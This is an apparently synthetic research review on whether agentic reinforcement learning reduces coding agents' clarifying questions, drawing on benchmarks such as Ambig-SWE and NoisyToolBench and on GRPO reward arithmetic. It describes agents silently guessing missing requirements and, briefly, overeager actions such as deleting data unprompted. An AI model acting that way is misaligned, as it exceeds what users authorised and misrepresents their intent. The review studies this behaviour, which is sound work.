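# Evidence that agentic reinforcement learning reduces clarification-seeking in language models

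## The claim and the evidence that could test it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project over many steps, mostly without supervision, until it reports a result. Its instructions are often incomplete. A user might type "leave inactive customers out of the monthly export" without saying how many days without an order make a customer inactive. The agent can ask the user for the cutoff, look for it in the project, for instance in billing code that already defines inactivity, or guess 90 days and build the feature on that guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of incomplete tasks, describes the same three options: seek information, request clarification, or proceed on an interpretation that may not match what the user meant.

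Some researchers think that agents guess too readily. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, write that today's coding agents have ways to ask the user questions but rarely use them at the right time. A common explanation is the way developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score depends only on the finished result, asking a question does not in itself raise the score, and over many thousands of tasks the model may come to ask less often. This explanation contains two claims that need different evidence: that models ask less after such training than before it, and that the training is the cause.

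### What counts as asking

A clarifying question asks the user for information needed to do the task as they intend. An underspecified task is one whose instruction omits information a competent person would need to succeed. The ask rate is the share of tasks on which a model asks the user at least one question, and the missed-question rate is the share of underspecified tasks on which it asks none. An ask rate means little unless it is compared between underspecified and fully specified tasks, because an agent that asks questions on every task would score 100%.

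Underspecification is easy to confuse with ambiguity. The phrase "inactive customers" has one reading here, but a number is missing. "Old customers" would have been ambiguous, because it could mean people who joined long ago or people who stopped buying. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models ask for missing facts in reasoning problems, defines the difference formally. It treats a request as a set of variables, a set of constraints and a target to solve for. An ambiguous request translates into several such problems, while an underspecified request translates into a single problem with too few values to solve. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't work out how many are left without knowing how many she started with.

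The distinction matters because a missing fact is harder to notice than an ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, while nothing in the wording marks a missing fact, and a model can silently assume a value for it. A model may therefore ask few questions because it never noticed that it lacked information, rather than because it is reluctant to ask.

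Researchers do not use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" consistently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts words with several possible meanings or referents as one type of underspecification. Huang and colleagues also count both ambiguity and missing information as underspecification, but build separate versions of each task for the two. In the ambiguous version of one task, a request for a precise line count becomes a request for "a suitable summary". In the version with missing information, the request names the input file but no output. Trinh and colleagues add contradictory instructions as a third type. Under the definition above, an ambiguous instruction counts as underspecified if a competent person could not tell which reading the user meant.

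An agent does not need to ask about many of the gaps in a task's instructions. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, separates gaps that are critical to the outcome from benign ones. Trinh and colleagues describe an experienced engineer who first works out what she can resolve alone, and asks when many readings are equally plausible and a wrong choice would waste hours. Their benchmark therefore includes only gaps that an agent cannot fill by searching or by a lucky guess. One of its database tasks requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is.

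Abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, is broader than asking. It includes replies that ask nothing, such as "I cannot tell which customers are inactive, so I have left the export unchanged". Seeking permission is different. If the agent proposed to delete the inactive customers from the database, it would know what it intended to do but would need the user's consent. Deleting them unprompted would be an overeager action, meaning a step beyond what the user asked for or authorised, taken to get the task done.

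Some agents and benchmarks separate missing information from the need for permission. The phone-operating agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has one action for a gap in the instruction and another for a consequence that only the user may accept, such as a payment. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, treats underspecification, infeasibility and the need for approval as separate reasons to turn to the user. Other studies count requests for information and permission together. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request "for task-relevant information or permission" as clarification, so their clarification rate can exceed the ask rate in the strict sense. An agent that constantly asked for permission would have a high clarification rate on their measure even if it never asked what the user wants.

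### How a reward on results could discourage questions

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses, and preference tuning moves it towards replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. A chat-tuned model has had mainly these two kinds of training after pretraining. An agentically trained model has had further training on multi-step tasks with tools, usually by reinforcement learning. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point during training.

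An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final result passes a check, such as a test suite. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. A model can be trained this way without using tools or taking actions, for example by writing out solutions to mathematics problems, so evidence about RLVR does not automatically apply to agents.

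One widely used algorithm for turning such scores into changes in the model is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the checker scores each. The algorithm then gives every attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

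Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a sensible question in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest of the attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, which scores each reasoning step and could in principle give a question its own credit.

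The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the model attempts the export task eight times, and the project's files do not contain the cutoff. In two attempts, the model asks the user for it. In the other six, it guesses, and two of the guesses happen to match the number that the hidden test expects. If nobody can answer, the two attempts with questions stall and score 0. The group then has two successes in eight, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each attempt with a question gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The two correct guesses get +1.73 each and the four wrong ones get −0.58 each, for an average of +0.19 across the six. Now suppose the environment includes a user who supplies the cutoff, so that both attempts with questions succeed, and the reward rule stays the same.

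| Training environment | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of asking | Average advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58 | +0.19 |
| A user answers | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The same reward rule encourages clarifying questions if the training environment contains someone to answer them, and discourages them if it doesn't. The one answering would usually be a simulated user, a second language model that holds the missing information. The agent questions it through an ask-user tool, a function it can call during a task.

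The result does not depend on the numbers chosen. If *q* is the share of attempts that ask, *a* their success rate, *g* the success rate of attempts that guess and *s* the standard deviation, then the average advantage of asking is (1 − *q*)(*a* − *g*) ÷ *s*. Its sign depends only on whether asking succeeds more often than guessing. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, notes that the convention for computing the standard deviation affects the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance changes −0.58 to −0.54 and +1.00 to +0.94, but the signs stay the same. They also stay the same in Dr. GRPO, a variant that, according to Gupta and Joshi, leaves out the standard deviation.

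The formula also applies to tasks that need no question. If the instruction had included the cutoff, the six attempts that went straight to work might all have succeeded, while the two that asked anyway failed because nobody answered. The mean would then be 0.75 and the advantage of asking −1.73, three times the penalty in the incomplete task. Training on complete tasks with nobody to answer would therefore discourage asking most strongly, and rightly so, because those tasks need no questions. The formula does not determine whether a model would also ask less on tasks where a question would have helped.

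Two things can weaken or remove the effect. First, as Gupta and Joshi note, a group gives no gradient when all its attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about asking from a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Second, GRPO can only reinforce behavior that the model tries. If a model asks a question on 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no questions, and even a helpful simulated user will have nothing to respond to in those groups.

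The assumption that an unanswered question scores 0 can also be challenged. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, a guide to testing agents on an open-source platform, describes an environment with no human user. In its example for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bug reports, any message from the agent to the user triggers a scripted reply telling the agent to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and never to ask for human help. An agent that asks here loses a turn and can then guess like agents that didn't ask. Its success rate would be close to theirs, and the pressure against asking would be slight. The guide concerns evaluation, so it does not establish how any developer trained a model.

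Published claims about this incentive mostly rest on this kind of reasoning. Trinh and colleagues argue that on the usual benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, call current agents "primarily optimized for isolated task completion". *SpeakRL* (2025) is more cautious, describing it as uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can lead agents to ask useful questions consistently. These are good reasons to run the experiment, but none is a measurement of how agentic training changed how often a model asks for clarification.

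### Rival explanations

Four other accounts would also produce agents that rarely ask:

- Earlier training stages may have set the habit before any agentic training began; in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, for instance, it is supervised fine-tuning that teaches the agent when to ask and when to go ahead.
- More capable models may be better at inferring or finding out what the user meant, and so have less need to ask.
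- The prompt may discourage questions, or the harness, which is the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools, may offer no convenient way to put one.
- Users may prefer not to be asked, and developers may build for that preference; Sun and colleagues include simulated users who want no questions among the 20 preferences they model.

Several of these explanations can be true at the same time, along with the reward explanation. A developer who believes that users dislike interruptions could act on that belief in the example responses, the reward and the prompt.

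### What each kind of comparison can show

The weakest evidence comes from comparing different models, such as an older chat-tuned model from one company and a newer agent from another. The two differ in size, pretraining data, every later training stage and often the prompt, so any of the explanations above could explain a gap in their ask rates. Huang and colleagues run each of five models in each of four harnesses, which separates the harness's effect from the model's, but this design cannot show which part of a model's training produced its behaviour.

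A better comparison is between a chat-tuned model and a coding agent that one developer built on the same pretrained base, because pretraining then can't explain a difference in how often they ask for clarification. The two models may still have been trained on different example responses and preference data, and outsiders may have no way to find out. A shared family name is not enough to make a comparison useful. Huang and colleagues test two DeepSeek models and two GPT models, but neither pair isolates a training stage.

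Comparing one model before and after a single training stage is even more informative. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) does this with a shopping assistant that must work out which object the user means. It tests the same underlying model untrained, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning that starts from the fine-tuned version. Any change between the last two checkpoints comes from the reinforcement learning stage. But that stage combines tasks, reward, environment and algorithm, and the design does not show which of them caused the change. The prompt also has to stay fixed. In this study, the untrained model is not told what the task is or that it may ask questions, so a comparison with it could mix the effect of training with the effect of instructions. To guard against this, the study also tests five prompted versions of the untrained model.

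Only a controlled run, which changes the reward or the environment and keeps everything else the same, can show that the proposed explanation accounts for a change in how often a model asks for clarification. Sun and colleagues come close to this. They train several versions of one 36-billion-parameter model with different rewards. One version is rewarded only for task success, while others are also rewarded for asking questions that require little effort from the user, for respecting the user's stated preferences, or for both. Another of their comparisons changes two things at once, because it compares agents trained without a user on task reward alone with agents trained with a user on the combined reward. Their proactivity score also measures how much effort the exchange requires from the user, which is related to the number of questions but doesn't count them.

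Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what a given reward does to a given model in a given environment. To use that result to explain a commercial agent's behaviour, researchers would also need to know whether the developer's training environments included anyone who could answer the agent's questions.

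## How often chat models asked before agentic training

Agentic training can only have reduced asking if chat-tuned models asked in the first place. Most measurements of how often they asked date from 2023 and 2024, and the results depend heavily on the setting. In open conversation, chat models almost never asked for clarification. When a software tool needed a value that the user had left out, some asked for it most of the time.

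### Open conversation

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared what people and models wrote at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: supporters talking to people in distress, teachers giving English lessons, and fundraisers talking to possible donors. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled each version as a clarification request, a follow-up question, an acknowledgement or none of these.

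The human supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of their messages, the teachers in 3.77% and the fundraisers in 0.28%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 0%, 0.57% and 0%. GPT-4 wrote its own replies only for the emotional-support conversations, where it asked for clarification in 0.35% of messages.

These are shares of messages, so the share of conversations containing a question would be higher. The emotional-support conversations had 22 messages each, about 11 of them from the supporter. If each of those 11 had an independent 3.05% chance of containing a clarification request, about 29% of conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 4% at GPT-4's rate. The clarification category covers only questions about what the other person meant, so it is narrower than "clarifying question" as defined above. Requests for further details count as follow-ups, which appeared in 27.87%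 of the supporters' messages and about 11% of GPT-3.5's. Counting follow-ups makes the relative gap smaller, but it is still large.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, used logs of real conversations. In WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of conversations with OpenAI models, assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. The abstract therefore describes models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But users and assistants have different roles. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, the assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks differ between the collections. Even so, a low rate per turn is weak evidence of reluctance to ask, because most turns may not need a question.

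To isolate the requests where a question would help, the same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening request alone how the user would continue, for example by correcting the assistant. They kept the requests with the strongest correct predictions, along with a set that called for no question. The models they tested asked the expected kind of question on 2.22% of the requests that called for one, and correctly refrained on 96.09% of the rest. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 25.26% overall. About a quarter of the requests need no question, so a model that never asked one would score about the same.

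Some of the prompts that RIFTS labels as needing clarification arguably don't need it. The label applies to code pasted without any instruction, which is clearly underspecified, but also to "What causes tailbone pain?", which a competent person could answer usefully without asking anything first. The models may therefore have missed necessary questions less often than the benchmark implies, although a rate of asking near 2% leaves little doubt that they rarely asked unprompted.

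### Missing values in tool calls

Missing information is easier to notice in requests that involve tools, because a function for setting an alarm, for example, has a slot for the time. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) edited the instructions for 200 clear tool-use tasks to introduce problems such as missing information or ambiguous references. Their benchmark, NoisyToolBench, measures how often a model asks the specific question the task requires. This is stricter than the ask rate, because irrelevant questions don't count. The table gives the results for tasks with missing information, first with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt and then with an added step telling the model to check the instruction and ask about any gap.

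| Model | Asked the right question, standard prompt | Asked the right question, told to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues attribute invented values to next-token prediction, the pretraining objective. On this view, a model that has learned to continue text will fill an empty slot with something plausible, such as a city when a weather query names none. They did not test this explanation. It may well explain how models come to invent values, but it cannot explain the differences in the table, since all eight models learned to predict text and their scores with the standard prompt range from 0% to 74%.

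The two lowest scores belong to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their scores are consistent with reinforcement learning discouraging questions, but the comparison is between different models, and training in reasoning is not agentic training. The second column shows that both models could recognise a missing value, since with one extra prompting step they asked about it in about four out of five tasks.

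### Preference tuning as a cause

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models tend to answer at once because of how developers collect preferences. Annotators usually see a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply. A direct answer looks more complete than a clarifying question, even if it misreads the request, and annotators never see the later answer that the question would improve. They may therefore favour the direct answer, and preference tuning would then teach the model to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this speculation and did not measure what annotators choose.

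*Grounding Gaps*, by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, found questions in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. The count includes every kind of question, even offers like "Would you like another example?" Because the dataset is synthetic, it cannot show what human annotators prefer.

They also trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They saved ten checkpoints in each stage and compared each checkpoint's messages with the human supporters'. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with the supporters about where to ask for clarification. Agreement fell during DPO, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement.

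How often a model asks is a separate measure from agreement about where to ask. Follow-up questions fell from 20.03% of messages in the fine-tuned model to 15.99% after DPO. Clarification requests went from 0.47% to 0.93%, but the margins of error (±0.5 and ±0.8 points) are too wide to tell whether they really increased. In a separate set of Llama 7B models, tuned on human feedback, the rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO. That average combines clarification requests with follow-ups and acknowledgements, so it does not show whether preference tuning reduced clarification requests.

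### Labelling replies by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to give questions credit for their later benefit. They used short factual questions from Google searches, many of which have several acceptable answers depending on what the searcher meant. Their "double-turn" labels replace the annotator's immediate impression with a simulation of the rest of the conversation:

1. The model being trained writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another model supplies one direct answer.
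2. For each acceptable answer in the dataset, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. A model trained for this step reads the reply and answers the original request.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who receive the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users whose wanted answer it matches.
5. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair becomes the preferred one, and a tie between a question and a direct answer goes to the direct answer. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

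With *k* simulated users, the score is (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the answer that user *i* wants, ŷᵢ is the answer they receive, and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Suppose four users ask who won the football final, and two of them mean American football. A direct answer about American football scores 0.5. If the model first asks which sport they mean and then answers three users correctly, the question scores 0.75 and becomes the preferred response. If the model gets only two right after asking, the scores tie and the direct answer is preferred. As with GRPO, asking has to succeed more often than guessing, and here its success also depends on how well the model uses the user's reply.

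They applied the method to three pretrained models without chat tuning. One version of each could choose between asking and answering. Its ask rate follows from its average number of turns, since a question adds exactly one turn. Two other versions always asked. One got its preference labels from the simulation and the other from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. For these, the table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted.

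| Base model | Ask rate after SFT | Ask rate after double-turn tuning | F1 when always asking, single-turn labels | F1 when always asking, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels produced more useful questions than single-turn labels, with gains of 4.4 to 5.6 points. They also raised the ask rate in every model that could choose whether to ask, so preference tuning does not always suppress questions. The experiment did not test whether single-turn labels make models less willing to ask, because the versions trained on them had to ask every time. A direct test would use single-turn labels to train the version that can choose, then check whether its ask rate falls.

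The extra questions were also poorly matched to ambiguity. The Llama 2 model's choice between asking and answering agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same ask rate. The model was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be enough, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choices.

### Newer conversational models

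By late 2025, models could look much more willing to ask. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 1,020 ambiguous opening requests. Asking was always the expected choice, so first-turn accuracy equals the ask rate. It ranged from 53.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 at 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 75.1%.

The prompt explains much of the contrast with RIFTS. Luo and colleagues told each model to decide between answering and asking, and to begin its reply with a phrase stating its choice. Their figures therefore measure how often a model chooses to ask when the prompt offers that option. DeepSeek-R1 asked more often than DeepSeek-V3 in their test (84.6% against 64.7%), and also in NoisyToolBench when the prompt told both models to ask. With NoisyToolBench's standard prompt, R1 asked less often than V3 (10% against 44%). A comparison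 between these two models could support or contradict the claim that reinforcement learning reduces asking, depending on the prompt alone.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially as a conversation goes on, but their results for later turns are more mixed. After a simulated user supplied precise details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in only 36.8% of cases and asked another question in the rest. When the user declined to clarify and told the model to proceed, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 14.5% of cases. Part of the reported decline in accuracy also seems to come from cumulative scoring. Qwen 2.5 7B made the expected choice on 87.4% of first turns and averaged 57.9% across the types of user reply. The product of those figures is 50.6%, exactly its reported second-turn accuracy, which suggests that a wrong first choice also counts against the second turn.

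The benchmark also lacks a clean baseline from before agentic training. The developers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, two of the ten models, also offer them for work with tools, so their ask rates may already include any effect of that training.

### How much further asking could fall

Most of the reluctance to ask for clarification in open conversation was already present in the chat models of 2023. GPT-3.5 asked in fewer than 1% of its messages, which agentic reinforcement learning cannot explain because it came later. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, but there is little evidence that it reduced clarification requests specifically. In tool-use tasks with missing information, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked the right question 74% of the time, so later training could have reduced asking there substantially.

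The size of the baseline also determines how easily a study could detect a reduction. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many tasks per model:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A study needs about 25 tasks to detect training that halves an ask rate of 74%, but about 2,300 if the initial rate is 2%. RIFTS would not detect even a complete loss of questions from such a low rate. A model that stopped asking on the 2.22% of requests where it used to ask would lose about 1.7 points on the overall score, while the margin of error on GPT-4o's score is ±3.54 points. Equal scores for a chat model and a more heavily trained one on a benchmark like this are therefore consistent with either no effect or a large relative effect.

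## Coding agents given incomplete bug reports: Ambig-SWE

Missing information is harder to spot in a vague bug report than in a tool call that lacks a value, and an agent can search the whole project before deciding whether it needs to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often six models consulted the user when given full bug reports and when given the same reports with details removed. Qwen 3 Coder, a model built for programming, never consulted the user, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so on more than half of the incomplete reports.

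### How the test works

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects. Each issue has tests that check whether a change to the code resolves it. Human annotators had already removed issues that lacked necessary information. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an audit that rated 76% of the issues in the original SWE-bench as at least somewhat underspecified.

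Vijayvargiya and colleagues created the incomplete versions by having GPT-4o summarise each issue so that an agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it from the summary. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. In one example, the summary describes a method failing when given bytes in Python 3 but does not name the method. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, can supply the name.

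This user holds the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the locations of the files that need changing. If a question goes beyond that, it replies that it doesn't have the information. The agent works in OpenHands, and the main experiment has three settings:

- **Full:** the agent receives the complete issue and cannot contact the user.
- **Hidden:** the agent receives the summary and cannot contact the user.
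- **Interaction:** the agent receives the summary and must question the user.

Every model resolved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, and more still in the Full setting. In the Interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Because the user's answers helped, an outcome reward would favour asking questions if the training environment included a similar user.

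The summaries are vaguer than most incomplete issues that people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the two and found that the natural issues contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. They used synthetic summaries because a naturally vague issue has no verified complete version to compare it with. Agents may notice missing information more easily in these summaries than in ordinary bug reports, so the measured ask rates may be higher than they would be in everyday use.

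Some summaries may also omit details that the agent could recover from the code. *LHAW* runs agents on each altered task to check whether the omission changes the outcome. Ambig-SWE doesn't check individual issues this way, although the lower scores in the Hidden setting show that the omissions mattered overall.

### Ask rates under three prompts

Neither the Hidden nor the Interaction setting can show whether an agent is willing to ask, because one rules out questions and the other requires them. A separate experiment gave the agents a choice. Each issue appeared in either its full or its summarised form, with one of three instructions:

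- **Neutral:** ask concise questions if anything is unclear or critical details are missing, and otherwise go ahead.
- **Moderate encouragement:** check carefully for missing information before starting, and skip questions only when sure that the details are complete.
- **Strong encouragement:** success depends on having all the relevant details, even minor ambiguities can matter, and clarifying questions take priority.

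Even the neutral prompt tells the agent that it may ask the user questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the models almost never did so without such an instruction.

The study reports how often agents failed to ask about summarised issues (the missed-question rate) and how often they turned to the user when the issue was complete (the false positive rate). The table shows the false positive rate beside the ask rate on incomplete issues, which is 100% minus the missed-question rate.

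| Model | Neutral: incomplete | Neutral: complete | Moderate: incomplete | Moderate: complete | Strong: incomplete | Strong: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 17% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 58% | 10% | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 91% | 24% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 34% | 6% |
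| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates measure how often an agent interacted with the user during its first three turns. This is close to counting questions, but it doesn't account for what each message asked. If each run used all 500 issues and summarised half of them, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

In the neutral results, DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, two chat-tuned models from 2024, asked on 69% and 43% of incomplete issues, while the newer coding model asked on none. This difference in ask rates fits the claim that agentic training reduces asking. However, Llama asked at least as often when nothing was missing, so its questions are weak evidence that it had noticed a gap. Training that removed those questions would lower the ask rate without losing a useful habit. DeepSeek-v2 was more selective, with an ask rate 39 points higher on incomplete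 issues than on complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest difference, at 48 points, despite asking less often than DeepSeek-v2.

The study also scores each model's accuracy at telling the two kinds of issue apart, but models that behave very differently can get similar scores. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama scored 52% by asking almost every time, and Qwen 3 Coder scored 50% by never asking.

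For some models, changing the prompt had a larger effect than switching models would have. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from 19% to 91% when the prompt changed from neutral to moderate. DeepSeek-v2 fell from 69% to 6% as the prompts encouraged asking more strongly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this result counterintuitive but do not explain it. A ranking based on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how training affected these models. Qwen 3 Coder is the exception, since none of the three prompts affected it.

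### Why Qwen 3 Coder never asked

Qwen 3 Coder could write useful questions. When the prompt made interaction compulsory, it wrote an average of 6.02 questions per issue, more than any other model. The averages were 4.57 for DeepSeek-v2, 4.03 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.80 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.49 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 2.61 for Llama 3.1. For an issue about Python "properties", its questions were which classes showed the problem and whether the word referred to a particular Python feature. The answers also gave Qwen a lot of new information. It scored 0.179 on a measure of how far the answers moved the agent's information from the original summary, compared with 0.171 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Llama.

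This suggests a disposition not to ask rather than an inability. However, the comparison of question counts is not quite fair. Qwen 3 Coder kept skipping the questions even when the standard prompt for the Interaction setting required them, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues added a step in which it could output only questions and then had to wait for answers. The other models had no such step, so some of the gap between 6.02 and 4.03 may come from the stronger instruction.

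The compulsory prompt also told every model that the user was holding back useful details, so Qwen had to work out what to ask but didn't have to notice that something was missing. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen could write questions, but not whether it failed to recognise the gaps when asking was optional. It would be surprising if it had overlooked every gap, given how vague the summaries were and how insistent the strong prompt was.

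Qwen may instead have believed that it could fill the gaps. In one Hidden run, on an issue about two-digit years in web dates, it recalled internet standards and common programming conventions, concluded that the existing cutoff was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. This recall may reflect good general knowledge or earlier exposure to the same issue. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified in their benchmark because leading models have memorised many of its problems. A model that recognises a bug has less need to ask about it, which is a form of the better-guessing explanation.

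Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a rigid routine for SWE-bench tasks. They observed that after the user told Qwen where a file was, it often searched the project and found the same file again. They also point out that Qwen resolved 52.4% of issues when it obtained file locations and 55.4% when it didn't. That comparison is weak because Qwen obtained locations for only about 93 issues, too few to distinguish a three-point difference from chance. The text also gives an overall rate of 46%, which is lower than both figures, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The repeated searches are better evidence of a fixed routine.

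Such a routine could come from reinforcement learning with nobody to answer questions, or from supervised fine-tuning on examples in which an agent explores, edits and tests without consulting anyone. The study doesn't include an earlier checkpoint of Qwen 3 Coder or a chat-tuned model built on the same pretrained base, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4

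Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of incomplete issues, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If Sonnet 4, the newer model, had more agentic training, then more of this training does not always lead to fewer questions.

The order reverses when the prompt encourages questions. Under moderate encouragement, Sonnet 4 asked on 58% of incomplete issues and Sonnet 3.5 on 91%. Under strong encouragement, the rates were 82% and 90%. Sonnet 3.5 also asked unnecessary questions on 36% of complete issues under strong encouragement, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4. The clearest difference is that Sonnet 4 was more selective than Sonnet 3.5 when encouraged to ask, which neither a simple decline nor a simple increase in asking would predict.

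Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder ran on a newer version of OpenHands with updated prompts and up to 100 steps per task, while the four older models were limited to 30. The harness or the prompts could therefore account for some of the difference between the two Sonnets.

Counting only questions asked in the first three turns may also affect the results for both Sonnet models, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe as tending to explore the code first and then ask only about what they could not find. If a model explores for four turns and asks a sensible question on the fifth, it is scored as not having asked. The researchers chose the short window because models that do not engage early rarely do so later, but they give no figures for late questions.

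Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in a set of database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had only the instruction. The missing information in Ambig-SWE is more obvious from the start, so the short window probably does less harm there. A short window would be a poor way to measure questions about gaps that appear only during the work.

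Results from one setting may not carry over to another, even for the same model. In a question-answering test, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 each asked for clarification in about 5% of cases or fewer. Sonnet 3.5 reached its 91% on incomplete bug reports only with a prompt that pushed it to look for gaps.

### Looking for Qwen 3 Coder's missing sibling

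The available results for other Qwen models don't agree on how often a chat-tuned sibling of Qwen 3 Coder would ask.

*Generation Space Size* (2025) gave several chat models 871 prompts and generated ten responses to each. Qwen3-8B asked for clarification at least once on 382 prompts (44%), the most of any model tested. Llama-8B-Instruct did so on 124 (14%). A prompt counted even if only one of its ten responses asked for clarification, so the rate per response could be much lower.

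A much larger general-purpose Qwen model asked less. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. The system prompt told the model to output code if the problem was clear and otherwise to ask one question at a time. An ideal model would have asked an average of 1.65 questions per problem.

| Model | Average questions per problem |
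|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.24 |

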